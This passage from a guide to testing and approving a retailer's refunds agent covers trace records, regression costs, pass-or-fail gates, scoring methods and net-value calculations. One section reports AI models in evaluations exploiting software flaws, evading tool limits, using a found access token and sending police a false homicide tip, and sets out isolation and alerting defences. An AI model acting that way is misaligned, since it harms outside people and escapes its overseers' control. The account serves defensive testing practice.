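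### What to fix and record

To repeat a test, another tester has to know exactly what the first one ran. El Filali and Bedar list a fixed model, prompt and set of tools, a controlled environment, repeated runs and observable traces. For the refunds agent, the record could contain the following.

| Item | What to record | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, effort setting, temperature and length limits | The supplier updates the model without changing its name |
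| Instructions | Full text, including the returns policy | An edited sentence changes the results |
| Tools | Descriptions, argument formats and software versions | A renamed field causes errors that look like the model's |
| Permissions | What the test account can read and change | The live agent has wider access than the tested one |
| Data state | A copy of the starting records and the simulated date | An order that was 29 days old in one test is 60 days old in the next |
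| Randomness | The run number and, where available, the random seed | Testers cannot repeat the same sequence of random choices |
| Simulated customer | Its model, instructions and facts | Easier customers make the agent look better |
| Graders | Code version, and the judge's model and instructions | A stricter judge makes the agent look worse |
| Outcome | Each grader's result, the final records, the cost and the time taken | Nobody can regrade the run after finding a fault in a grader |

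A model may produce different words each time it runs, even with the same seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices). El Filali and Bedar note that different chips or numerical precision can change its output, and a company that rents a model usually can't control either. A repeatable result therefore means a similar success rate over many runs.

Some servers silently drop the end of an input that is too long, and the agent then fails because it never received the whole request. For the refunds agent, this could happen when a customer replies beneath a long chain of earlier emails. To detect this, the harness should record how much text it sent and how much the model received.

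The same records will later help the retailer assess changes to the live agent.

### Keeping full traces

A company may need to search old tests for a problem it wasn't looking for when it ran them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. Anthropic searched about 141,000 traces for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cyber security tests, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

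In August, while preparing traces for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that an earlier search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million traces for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could search for these incidents only because it had kept more than test scores.

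Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle for the retailer. A 10,000-token trace takes about 40 kilobytes as text, so 300,000 traces would fit in 12 gigabytes. The retailer should keep traces from successful runs too, since a later search may find a fault that the original graders missed. Developers should be able to read the traces but not alter them, because auditors and investigators may need them as evidence.

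### Testing every change and every release

El Filali and Bedar describe two uses for a test suite. At first, its difficult tasks help developers improve the agent. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the suite becomes a regression test, which shows whether a change has broken something that used to work.

Regression tests are most useful when they run on every change, so they have to be cheap. The retailer could run 60 common scenarios with scripted customer messages, at $0.50 per scenario. It could also use the agent's credentials directly to request another customer's order and to try to pay $501 to one card. These two checks cost almost nothing because they don't use the model. If either attempt succeeded, the retailer would block the change.

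If a change broke 5% of cases, a test of 60 cases would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If it broke only 1%, the chance would be 45%. The fast check is good at finding faults that affect many cases, but it can't replace a fuller test before release.

It can also raise false alarms. If an unchanged agent succeeds on these scenarios 99.5% of the time, at least one of the 60 runs will fail in 26% of checks. Developers who see a false alarm every fourth time will start ignoring the alarms. The harness could rerun a failed scenario ten times with both the old and new versions, and block the change if the new version performs clearly worse.

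The costs might look like this.

| When | What runs | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Common scenarios with scripted messages | 60 | $30 |
| Before release | Hidden scenarios in the live mix | 2,000 | $2,000 |
| Before release | 50 common scenarios, 20 times each | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Before release | Scenarios with tool faults | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Before release | Adaptive injection attempts | 2,000 | $1,000 |

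With 1,000 changes and 12 releases a year, the fast checks would cost $30,000 and the release tests $60,000, not including staff time. Running the full suite on every change would cost about $5 million.

Some changes should trigger the full suite immediately. A new model can alter the agent's behaviour in any case it handles, whereas a new email signature probably affects very few. If the retailer has to cut costs, it could release less often, which saves $5,000 for each release it skips. Halving the number of hidden scenarios would save only $1,000 per release and make it harder to show that the agent meets the 99% requirement.

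### Anthropic's unintended actions during tests

A test can cause harm if the agent reaches real systems. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had reached such systems. Models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

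In one case, testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved homicide, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The page contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

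The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model sent the police a tip, which their system marked as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police learned of it on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable.

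Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It still turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted by Bot Mutiny).

Turning off the internet can make a model developer's tests unrealistic and their results hard to compare across setups. Park (2026), in a Korean-language summary of Anthropic's findings for the PyTorch Korea forum, explains that most of the cases came from public tests of web search, which developers normally run on the live internet for these reasons. The retailer, however, can test its refunds agent offline because it can simulate all three of the agent's tools.

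Claude Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people during AISI's cyber security tests was more serious. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of released products. A retailer should not expect a similar rate from a refunds agent. The police tip is more relevant because filling in a web form is ordinary office work.

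### Isolation, test credentials and alerts

After the July incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A misconfiguration by an outside partner was enough to connect the models to the internet. Anthropic now asks partners that run cyber tests with reduced safeguards to use several layers. The retailer can adapt three of these measures and doesn't need them all.

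The test environment should block all outgoing connections except the one to the model's supplier. Before every batch of tests, the harness should try to reach a public website, the live payment system and the real mail server, and stop the run if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. That would be excessive for an agent with three simulated tools, but sensible for one that runs code.

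The agent's account should work only in the test environment. Copies of business software often contain live passwords in their settings files. The retailer must remove these because an agent may use any credential it finds. In one case Park describes, Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server. Anthropic also recommends keeping the keys to the model's own service outside the test environment.

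**Alerts.** Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. The retailer can use a simpler rule that stops the batch and notifies the engineer on duty after any attempt to contact an address outside the approved list. Reviewing a sample of traces afterwards, as Anthropic generally did before, takes less work but would probably miss a rare incident or find it too late.

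Anthropic also tells partners to state a test's limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. In the July incidents, a false statement of this kind may have led the models to treat real systems as simulated.

This advice partly conflicts with realistic testing. If the retailer adds warnings that the live agent won't receive, it tests a different set of instructions and may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The retailer could instead give both the test and live agents a rule such as "use only the tools provided", and rely on the network block for protection.

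Impossible tasks create a similar problem. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way to do it. But the retailer needs some tests with no permitted way to satisfy the customer, such as the headphones case, and others in which a tool stays broken. It should run these only after checking that the test environment is isolated.

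### Building or buying the test system

The retailer could buy its harness, trace store and trace viewer, since these are similar across companies and a purchased product may be cheaper and better maintained. Scenarios and correct results depend on the retailer's own policy, so an outside supplier would need help from the retailer's staff to produce them. A company with one agent and three tools could reasonably build its own simulated systems, while one with dozens of agents would benefit more from a shared platform.

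A company that buys a test environment still needs to inspect it. All four break-ins that Anthropic found occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The retailer should run its own connection tests and make sure it can export every trace if it changes supplier.

Product demonstrations are poor evidence of quality. Ali and colleagues describe a global bank's comparison of ten agent platforms, in which a panel watched live demonstrations and scored nine capabilities, including memory, planning and tool use. Eight of the nine scores closely tracked the total, with correlations of at least 0.93 out of 1. The exception was ease of use, at 0.66. Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency across all nine scores, was 0.98 out of 1. Across such different products, strength in memory should not track support for technical standards so closely. They suspect a halo effect, in which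 a good overall impression raises the scores for separate capabilities.

The researchers recommend scoring capabilities in separate sessions and asking suppliers for traces and evaluation reports instead of spoken assurances. The bank hadn't kept each panel member's scores, so the researchers couldn't calculate how closely the members agreed.

A vendor that supplies both the agent and its grader has a conflict of interest. It gains from high scores and may choose the scenarios, define success and adjust the agent to suit the grader. The results can be misleading even if the vendor acts honestly. El Filali and Bedar note that model judges tend to favour output from their own model family. A judge built on the same model as the agent might also misread the returns policy in the same way and approve the resulting errors.

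Vendors may understand their platforms best and can record internal steps that customers cannot see, so their tools are useful for finding the cause of a failure. But the retailer should decide for itself whether a failure occurred. It can keep the hidden scenarios, calculate the correct refunds and read the payment records directly. If it needs a model judge, it can choose one from another developer and check it against cases that staff have labelled.

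An internal development team has a similar conflict of interest if it controls the tests for an agent it wants to release. The retailer could give the hidden scenarios and graders to staff who report to the finance director, who is responsible for losses from wrong refunds.

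## Combining results with gates and scores

After testing, the retailer must combine each candidate agent's error rate, injection success rate, cost per case and other results into one verdict. A weighted score adds the results together, so a good result can make up for a bad one. A pass-or-fail gate, like the one that protects the retailer's customer data, rules out any agent that fails it, however good its other results are. The retailer could therefore choose a different agent depending on which method it uses.

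### The CLEAR framework

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a weighted score for company agents called CLEAR, after the five dimensions it combines.

- **Cost** is the spending per task. Mehta also calculates cost-normalised accuracy, which is the success rate divided by the cost in dollars, times 100.
- **Latency** is the time an agent takes to finish a task. A related measure is the share of tasks finished within an agreed limit, such as 3 seconds for customer support.
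- **Efficacy** is the success rate.
- **Assurance** covers security and policy. Its main measure is 1 − (policy violations / policy-critical actions).
- **Reliability** is pass^8, which Mehta writes as pass@8.

The formula is:

CLEAR = w₁ × cost + w₂ × latency + w₃ × efficacy + w₄ × assurance + w₅ × reliability

The weights add up to 1. Each is 0.2 by default, but a company can change them. For financial services, Mehta suggests 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance. Cost and latency must first be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 that depends on the best and worst agents in the comparison.

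Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks in areas such as customer support, software development and compliance, and ran 60 of the tasks ten times each to measure reliability. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the published results with equal weights, giving 1 to the cheapest and fastest agent and 0 to the most expensive and slowest.

| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Seconds | Policy adherence | Pass^8 | CLEAR |
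|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 |

Reflexion, which reviews its own work and tries again, completed the most tasks but ranks last because it was the slowest and most expensive. Domain-Tuned, a smaller model trained for this kind of work, ranks first. The underlying models are now old, so the table is mainly useful for showing how the score works.

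One weakness is that an agent's score depends on its competitors. If Reflexion dropped out, ReAct-GPT4 would become the slowest and most expensive agent, and its score would fall from 0.63 to 0.44 although nothing about it had changed. Cost-normalised accuracy leaves out what failures cost the company, so an agent that succeeded half the time at one cent per task would score 5,000, compared with 260 for Domain-Tuned.

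Some of the published figures also conflict. Domain-Tuned's pass^8 is higher than its single-run success rate. This would be impossible on the same set of tasks, so it must come from the smaller sample. Its results for the six areas of work average 73.4%, not the published 70.3%, and the higher figure would put it ahead of ReAct-GPT4 on success as well.

### What the experts' ratings show

To check the framework, Mehta asked 15 people who lead AI deployments to look at results from 40 tasks each and rate the agents' readiness on a five-point scale. The full CLEAR score correlated with these ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.41 for the success rate alone and 0.58 for success and cost together.

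The correlation shows that CLEAR resembles the way these experts judge readiness. This is unsurprising, since they said they cared most about reliability, then policy compliance and cost, all of which the success rate leaves out. The paper's abstract describes CLEAR as predicting "production success", but the experts rated test results, and the study did not follow any agent into production. It therefore doesn't show whether the agents they preferred would cause fewer losses.

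### How an average can hide a danger

Mehta writes that one unauthorised disclosure can invalidate an otherwise perfect performance, but the formula lets speed offset policy violations. Ten more violations in every 100 policy-critical actions would lower an agent's score by only 0.02. Among the six agents above, finishing tasks 0.9 seconds faster would make up for that loss.

This can change a decision. In a hypothetical example, a company scores two agents on four equally weighted measures.

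| | Success | Cost | Speed | Policy compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.8625 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.8475 |

Agent A wins, although by Mehta's definition it breaks policy in 40 of every 100 actions where policy matters. A gate that requires compliance of at least 0.98 excludes agent A and leaves agent B.

Giving compliance more weight would not fully fix the average. Agent B wins once that weight exceeds 28%, but at 30%, a third agent with the same 0.60 for compliance and perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.88 and beat agent B's 0.857. As long as compliance is one term in a sum, high enough scores on the other measures can outweigh a serious compliance failure.

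Other kinds of average penalise low scores more. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compares several of them. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and the harmonic mean penalises low scores even more. The minimum takes the lowest score.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.863 | 0.848 | A |
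| Geometric mean | 0.847 | 0.844 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.829 | 0.840 | B |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |

Agent A still wins under the geometric mean, which excludes an agent only if one of its scores is zero. The minimum gives the right answer here, but it treats 0.80 for speed as just as bad as 0.80 for compliance. A gate lets the company set a strict limit on compliance and a loose one on speed.

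Averaging also treats a point on one measure as worth the same as a point on another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 mean the same in both. The retailer would have to decide how many seconds of waiting are equivalent to one leaked address, and few privacy directors would agree to set that number.

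Some companies will still want one number to report to senior management. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes an index that takes the geometric mean of four scores. If the agent has a critical fault, such as a breach in its use of tools, the index caps the result below the level needed for approval. Missing evidence on a required dimension also triggers a cap. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software that calculates the index, but any company could apply the same cap in a spreadsheet.

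### The bank's comparison of ten platforms

The global bank whose demonstrations Ali and colleagues analysed used scores but no gates. For each platform, the bank added up the panel's average ratings on the nine capabilities to get a total out of 90.

The vendors demonstrated their platforms on three kinds of work: estimating counterparty credit risk (what the bank could lose if a trading partner failed to pay), answering questions from documents, and automating a process with several steps. The totals fell into three groups.

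| Tier | Platforms | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2O.ai, Google, Microsoft, Writer, Letta | 61.7 to 69.2 |
| 2 | Glean, CrewAI, UiPath | 41.4 to 43.0 |
| 3 | Portia AI, Squid AI | 32.0 to 37.0 |

The gap between the first two tiers was 18.7 points, far more than the 7.5 points between the best and worst platforms in tier 1. The researchers recalculated the totals twice, first giving extra weight to governance and then to ease of use for developers. Some platforms moved up or down within their tier, but none changed tier.

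The bank had no direct evidence that the ratings were accurate. Its staff had helped the vendors prepare, and the vendors supplied their own figures for cost and speed. In the credit-risk work, the panel judged how well a platform adapted to an unfamiliar subject but didn't check whether its answers were correct. The bank had not kept individual ratings, but the researchers estimate from the decimals in the averages that some platforms had about three raters and others about ten. The bank also did no adversarial testing, so a platform could have reached tier 1 even if it obeyed any instruction hidden in a document.

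### What Cronbach's alpha reveals

For k scores, the formula for Cronbach's alpha is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the separate variances / variance of the totals)

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. If the nine ratings were unrelated, their separate variances would add up to the variance of the totals, and alpha would be 0. Alpha would be 1 if each platform got the same rating for all nine capabilities. In the bank's data, the separate variances add up to 26.0 and the variance of the totals is 198.5, so alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 26.0 / 198.5), or 0.98.

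A high alpha is usually welcome in a single-subject exam because it suggests that the questions measure the same knowledge. But Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, warn that a value above 0.90 may mean some questions repeat each other. The bank wanted nine separate judgements, but Ali and colleagues conclude that it got "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine", which they attribute to the halo effect.

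Portia AI's results support that explanation. The panel gave it 2.33 for evaluation and explainability, the lowest rating in that column, although its documentation describes tools for both. Its demonstration probably didn't show those tools. However, the panel rated Microsoft lower for ease of use than any other tier 1 platform, so a good overall impression did not raise every rating equally.

Alpha can't show why the scores moved together. A company with more engineers might build a product that really is better at everything. Repeating the calculation for the five tier 1 platforms alone gives about 0.68, which suggests that much of the 0.98 comes from the large gap between those five and the rest. That gap could reflect either better products or better demonstrations. (Alpha also tends to fall when the products are more alike, so 0.68 does not rule out a halo effect within tier 1.)

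The halo effect also weakens the evidence from the alternative weightings. If all nine ratings rise and fall together, almost any set of weights will produce the same tiers, whether or not the ratings are right.

### The gate-then-score rule

After analysing the comparison, Ali and colleagues proposed a different procedure for the next one.

1. Test every platform against a set of gates, including correct authorisation, complete traces, resistance to injection and a minimum level of reliability. Exclude any platform that fails one.
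2. Convert the remaining platforms' ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them, using weights suited to the risk of the work.
3. Choose the highest score among those within set limits on cost and delay.
4. Run a pilot to find out whether the platform is worth its cost.

With equal weights, H2O.ai would score 0.74 and Google 0.72. If H2O.ai failed the injection gate and Google passed, Google would win. The bank's comparison has no results for any of the gates, so it can't show which platforms would have passed.

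The gates also don't correct the ratings used in the second step. A panel that had watched polished demonstrations would still rank the remaining platforms partly on presentation. The retailer can avoid this by scoring the platforms on measured results, such as cost per case and time to resolve a complaint.

For the refunds agent, the gates would be the requirements in the risk register. The retailer would then choose the cheapest or fastest agent among those that passed. If none passed, it would deploy none of them or give an agent less authority and test it again. An average, by contrast, always ranks some agent first, even when none is good enough. In the earlier example, a second gate requiring a success score of 0.90 would exclude agent B as well as agent A.

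### Are the cut-offs arbitrary?

An agent that scores 0.981 passes a gate set at 0.98 and one that scores 0.979 fails, although no customer would notice the difference. *AgentStripes* (2026) assigns maturity levels to agents based on their published code, using gates that its designers set by their own judgement. The safety gate determined the level of 20 of the projects they assessed, and loosening it by one point would have changed the final level of 13 projects.

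The best reply is to derive each limit from a loss that somebody has agreed to accept. The 1% limit on wrong refunds, for example, corresponds to the $80,000 a year that the finance director accepts. A limit of $90,000 might have been equally reasonable, but the finance director can defend a sum of money to colleagues more easily than a compliance score of 0.98. Some gates don't need a number, such as whether the order system rejects requests for other customers' orders.

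A company can also use two limits instead of one. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes rejecting a system that misses the looser limit and approving one that meets the stricter limit. A system between the two gets conditional approval, with either extra review or a narrower scope, and a deadline for improvement. The retailer might set the stricter limit for wrong refunds at 1% and the looser one at 2%. An agent between them could go live if staff approved enough of the larger refunds to keep losses within $80,000.

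Under the *EnterpriseVal* procedure, the business owner, the system's owner and the risk department agree on the limits before anyone sees the results. They first describe the harm each measure is supposed to prevent, and a measure can become a gate only if that harm is serious. They then sign the document, and any later change is recorded as a deviation.

In a pilot at a bank, writing the limits down exposed a mistake. For irrelevant material in draft credit memos, staff had set the supposedly stricter limit at 55% and the looser one at 50%, so a model at 52% would have met the stricter limit and failed the looser one. The mistake didn't affect the result, because both models produced less than 30%.

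### Results near the line

The same pilot shows how measurement error can decide a result. To pass, a checking step had to find more than 80% of the policy items that a draft memo had missed or breached. With Gemini 2.5 it found exactly 80%, which put that system in the conditional group, while with Llama 4 it found 95% and passed. The bank had not recorded how many items it checked, so nobody could calculate the uncertainty. Ali and colleagues conclude that the bank should have responded by grading more items.

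Inspectors of physical goods have long dealt with this problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to deciding whether measured goods meet a specification, explains that an inspector who accepts everything within the limit can have a 50% chance of being wrong when a measurement is exactly at the limit. The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the measurement at which the inspector acts. In the guide's speeding example, police using a radar with a 2% uncertainty would need a reading of 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver had exceeded 100 km/h.

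For an agent, the margin should usually make approval harder. If the retailer tests 2,000 cases, it could approve any agent with no more than 20 wrong refunds, which is 1% of the cases. Or it could require the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 1%, which allows at most 11 wrong refunds.

| Agent's true error rate | Chance of passing with a limit of 20 | Chance of passing with a limit of 11 |
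|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Over 99% | 70% |
| 0.8% | 87% | 13% |
| 1.0% | 56% | 2% |
| 1.2% | 24% | Under 1% |

With a limit of 20, an agent that makes too many errors has a 24% chance of approval. With a limit of 11, such an agent is almost never approved, but an agent with half the permitted error rate fails 30% of the time. More testing reduces both kinds of mistake. Testing 8,000 cases would cost $8,000 and let the retailer keep the stricter rule while almost always approving the agent with a 0.5% error rate.

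Adding gates makes it more likely that a good agent will fail one by bad luck. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent gates, it has a 74% chance of passing them all. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, found a similar effect among 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three exams. They estimated that only 36% of the students who failed overall lacked the required knowledge, and that the rest had it but failed by chance.

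The retailer should therefore reserve gates for serious harms and put everything else in the score. If an agent narrowly fails a gate based on an error rate, the retailer can collect more evidence before rejecting the agent. A disclosure or a broken permission limit needs an investigation, because it shows that the failure can happen.

### Gaming

A development team that fails a gate can run the test again. An agent with a true error rate of 1.2% has a 24% chance of passing under the 20-error limit on one attempt, but a 56% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Möltner and colleagues estimated that if students could retake each exam twice without learning anything in between, more than half of the unqualified students would pass.

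The retailer can prevent this by recording every attempt. If the agent hasn't changed, the testers should add the new results to the old ones and judge the total. If it has changed, the next test should use new hidden scenarios.

Teams can also pass a gate in a way that defeats its purpose, such as making the agent refuse every request. Each gate against a harmful action therefore needs a matching requirement that the agent still does its job.

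A missing result should block approval too, or teams will have a reason to skip the tests they expect to fail. The report should still distinguish a missing result from a failed test. In *AgentStripes*, some projects got low safety ratings because the material under review did not include the relevant files, and supplying a missing file takes much less work than fixing an unsafe agent.

Weighted scores are at least as easy to manipulate, because whoever sets the weights can often choose the winner. In the *EnterpriseVal* pilot, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 2.59 to 2.45 with equal weights. With more weight on citations and unsupported statements, Gemini 2.5 won 2.62 to 2.37. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends publishing the weights before the evaluation and reporting how the result changes under other plausible weights. If the ranking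 changes, the person responsible for the decision should choose between the agents openly and give a reason.

### Evidence that gates work better

The case for gates rests mostly on reasoning. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess how well people use AI at work, found no study that compared gates with weighted totals for deciding who was ready for a task. It recommends checking how often a gate passes people who aren't ready and fails people who are. *EnterpriseVal* also offers only a hypothesis that companies using gates later reverse fewer approvals.

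A company with many agents could test that hypothesis on its own records by applying both methods to the original test results of agents it has already deployed, then comparing the verdicts with what happened. Rejected agents would be missing from the comparison, so the company could find harmful approvals but not good agents that a gate had wrongly excluded. A retailer with one agent has no such records, but it can still justify a gate on customer data because the privacy director has already decided that lower costs do not make up for a disclosure.

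## Weighing residual risk against business value

An agent that passes every gate may still cost more than it saves, once the company counts its running costs, the staff who check its work and the losses it causes. To find out, the company has to compare the benefit and the residual risk in one calculation, and decide which losses are too large or too uncertain to assess this way.

### The net-value formula

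Ali and colleagues propose a formula for the net value of an automated process:

net value = T + E + R − C − O − L

| Term | Meaning | Refunds agent, per year |
|---|---|---|
| T | Labour saved, at the full cost of employing staff | $1,200,000 |
| E | Cost of errors that staff no longer make | $0 for now |
| R | Added revenue | $0 |
| C | Computing and tools | $100,000 |
| O | Oversight, including approvals, exceptions and audits | Depends on how many cases staff review |
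| L | Expected loss from the agent's mistakes | Depends on the error rate and the reviews |

Expected loss is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its average cost, summed over all events. Ali and colleagues write that oversight and expected loss often outweigh everything else in financial services. An agent could save analysts many hours and still have a negative net value because it makes a serious misstatement in the accounts more likely.

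They call the formula a hypothesis and want every figure in it to come from a pilot. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

Setting E to zero assumes that the retailer's staff never pay a wrong refund. If they currently get 1% of cases wrong, E adds $80,000 to the agent's value. The table also leaves out the $90,000 a year that the retailer spends on tests. Neither amount depends on how many cases staff review, so both affect whether to deploy the agent but not how closely to supervise it.

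### Three levels of review

Suppose the pilot shows that the agent pays the wrong refund in 2% of cases. That is 4,000 wrong refunds a year, which cost $160,000. Employee review costs $2 per proposed refund and catches 75% of the wrong ones. The 15% of cases with the largest refunds account for 60% of the losses.

| | No review | Review every case | Review the riskiest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
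| Running costs | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Reviews | $0 | −$400,000 | −$60,000 |
| Remaining wrong refunds | −$160,000 | −$40,000 | −$88,000 |
| **Net value** | **$940,000** | **$660,000** | **$952,000** |

Reviewing every case costs $400,000 and prevents only $120,000 in losses. Reviewing the riskiest 15% costs $60,000 and prevents $72,000, so it has the highest net value.

Selective review is worth only $12,000 more than full autonomy, and small changes in the assumptions would reverse that. It loses its advantage if the agent's error rate is below 1.67%, reviewers catch fewer than 62.5% of the errors, or the reviewed cases account for less than half of the losses. If staff checked 5,000 of the pilot's cases by hand, the confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1.6% to 2.4%. That range includes the 1.67% threshold, so the retailer couldn't be sure which option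 is worth more.

The finance director will tolerate $80,000 a year in wrong refunds, which rules out full autonomy and narrowly rules out the selective option. Raising the catch rate from 75% to 83.3% would bring the losses down to $80,000. Alternatively, staff could review more cases. About 28,000 extra reviews would be enough even if the remaining losses were spread evenly, and the net value would fall to roughly $903,000. Meeting the tolerance would therefore cost at most $49,000 a year, which the finance director can weigh against the extra protection.

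### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the price of the review:

catch rate × expected loss > cost of review

If a review costs $2 and catches 75% of errors, it is worth its cost only when a case's expected loss exceeds $2 / 0.75, or $2.67. The average refund case has an expected loss of 2% × $40 = $0.80, so reviewing every case would cost more than it saves. The riskiest 15% of cases have an average expected loss of $3.20, which is above the threshold, compared with $0.38 for the rest.

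The retailer can use this to set the refund size above which its software sends a case for review. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, whatever their size, and each mistake loses the whole refund, the expected loss exceeds $2.67 on refunds above about $133. If the agent gets 10% of gift returns wrong, the cut-off for those is about $27. Applying the $133 cut-off to all refunds would miss many gift returns that deserve a review.

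The $2.67 threshold holds only if reviewers never block a correct refund. If they block 1% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs $20 in complaints and extra work, the cost of a review rises to about $2.20 and the threshold to $2.93. A pilot should therefore record the correct refunds that reviewers blocked as well as the wrong ones they missed.

### Adding the risk of disclosure

The comparison of review options covers only wrong refunds. After 1,000 clean test runs, the retailer still can't rule out a disclosure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 600 incidents a year. At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 million and turn the agent's estimated value of $952,000 a year into a loss of about $14 million.

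The $15 million is the highest loss consistent with the test result, not a forecast. Using it as the expected loss would make almost any project look unviable after a small test, but entering zero would treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. The retailer can calculate how many disclosures would cancel the benefit. At $25,000 each, 38 a year would offset almost all of the $952,000. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 16,000 clean runs and cost $16,000.

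That test would show that the agent probably saves money overall, but it would not rule out far more than the two disclosures a year that the privacy director accepts. The case for launching therefore depends on restricting the agent's access to data. Even an agent that never paid a wrong refund and needed no reviews would be worth only $148,000 more than the selective option, which is less than the cost of six disclosures.

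The restrictions on the order and email systems would not prevent every disclosure, but if two still happened each year, the net value would be $902,000. Staff may also have to handle gift returns that the restrictions stop the agent from looking up. If those are 5% of cases, the retailer would lose $55,000 in savings, which is less than the cost of three disclosures.

### Measuring the tail

Expected loss is an average, so it can be the same for a steady cost and a small chance of disaster. Risk managers use two other measures for the worst outcomes, known as the tail. **Value at risk** (VaR) is the loss that a company will not exceed in a chosen share of years, such as 95%. **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 5%.

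The three hypothetical agents below have the same expected loss.

| Agent | Yearly loss | Expected loss | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| B | 10% chance of $500,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | 1% chance of $5 million | $50,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Agent C looks safest on VaR because it loses nothing in 99 years out of 100, but it ranks last on CVaR, which includes the $5 million loss in the remaining year. A small retailer that could not survive that loss should prefer agent A, even though the agents have the same expected loss.

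Tail measures matter little for wrong refunds if the errors are independent. With 4,000 expected errors at $40 each, the 95% VaR is about $164,000, compared with an average loss of $160,000. Tail measures matter more when many errors have the same cause. For example, a faulty update that raised the error rate to 10% for a month would add about $53,000 in losses.

CVaR is also hard to estimate. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 years of records. The company has to imagine the disaster and guess its probability, so a CVaR that looks precise may rest on one person's guess.

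### Two published models of residual risk

Some researchers have tried to build the agent's behaviour and the company's controls into a single measure. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, treats an agent as acting on beliefs about a situation it cannot see directly, such as whether a market is calm or in crisis. A language model estimates the probability of each situation, and a statistical filter combines that estimate with the previous beliefs. The risk measure is:

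Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + change in beliefs) × CVaR

Uncertainty runs from 0, when the system is certain of one situation, to 1, when it considers every situation equally likely. Dixon then allows for controls:

residual risk = (1 − control effectiveness) × Belief-at-Risk

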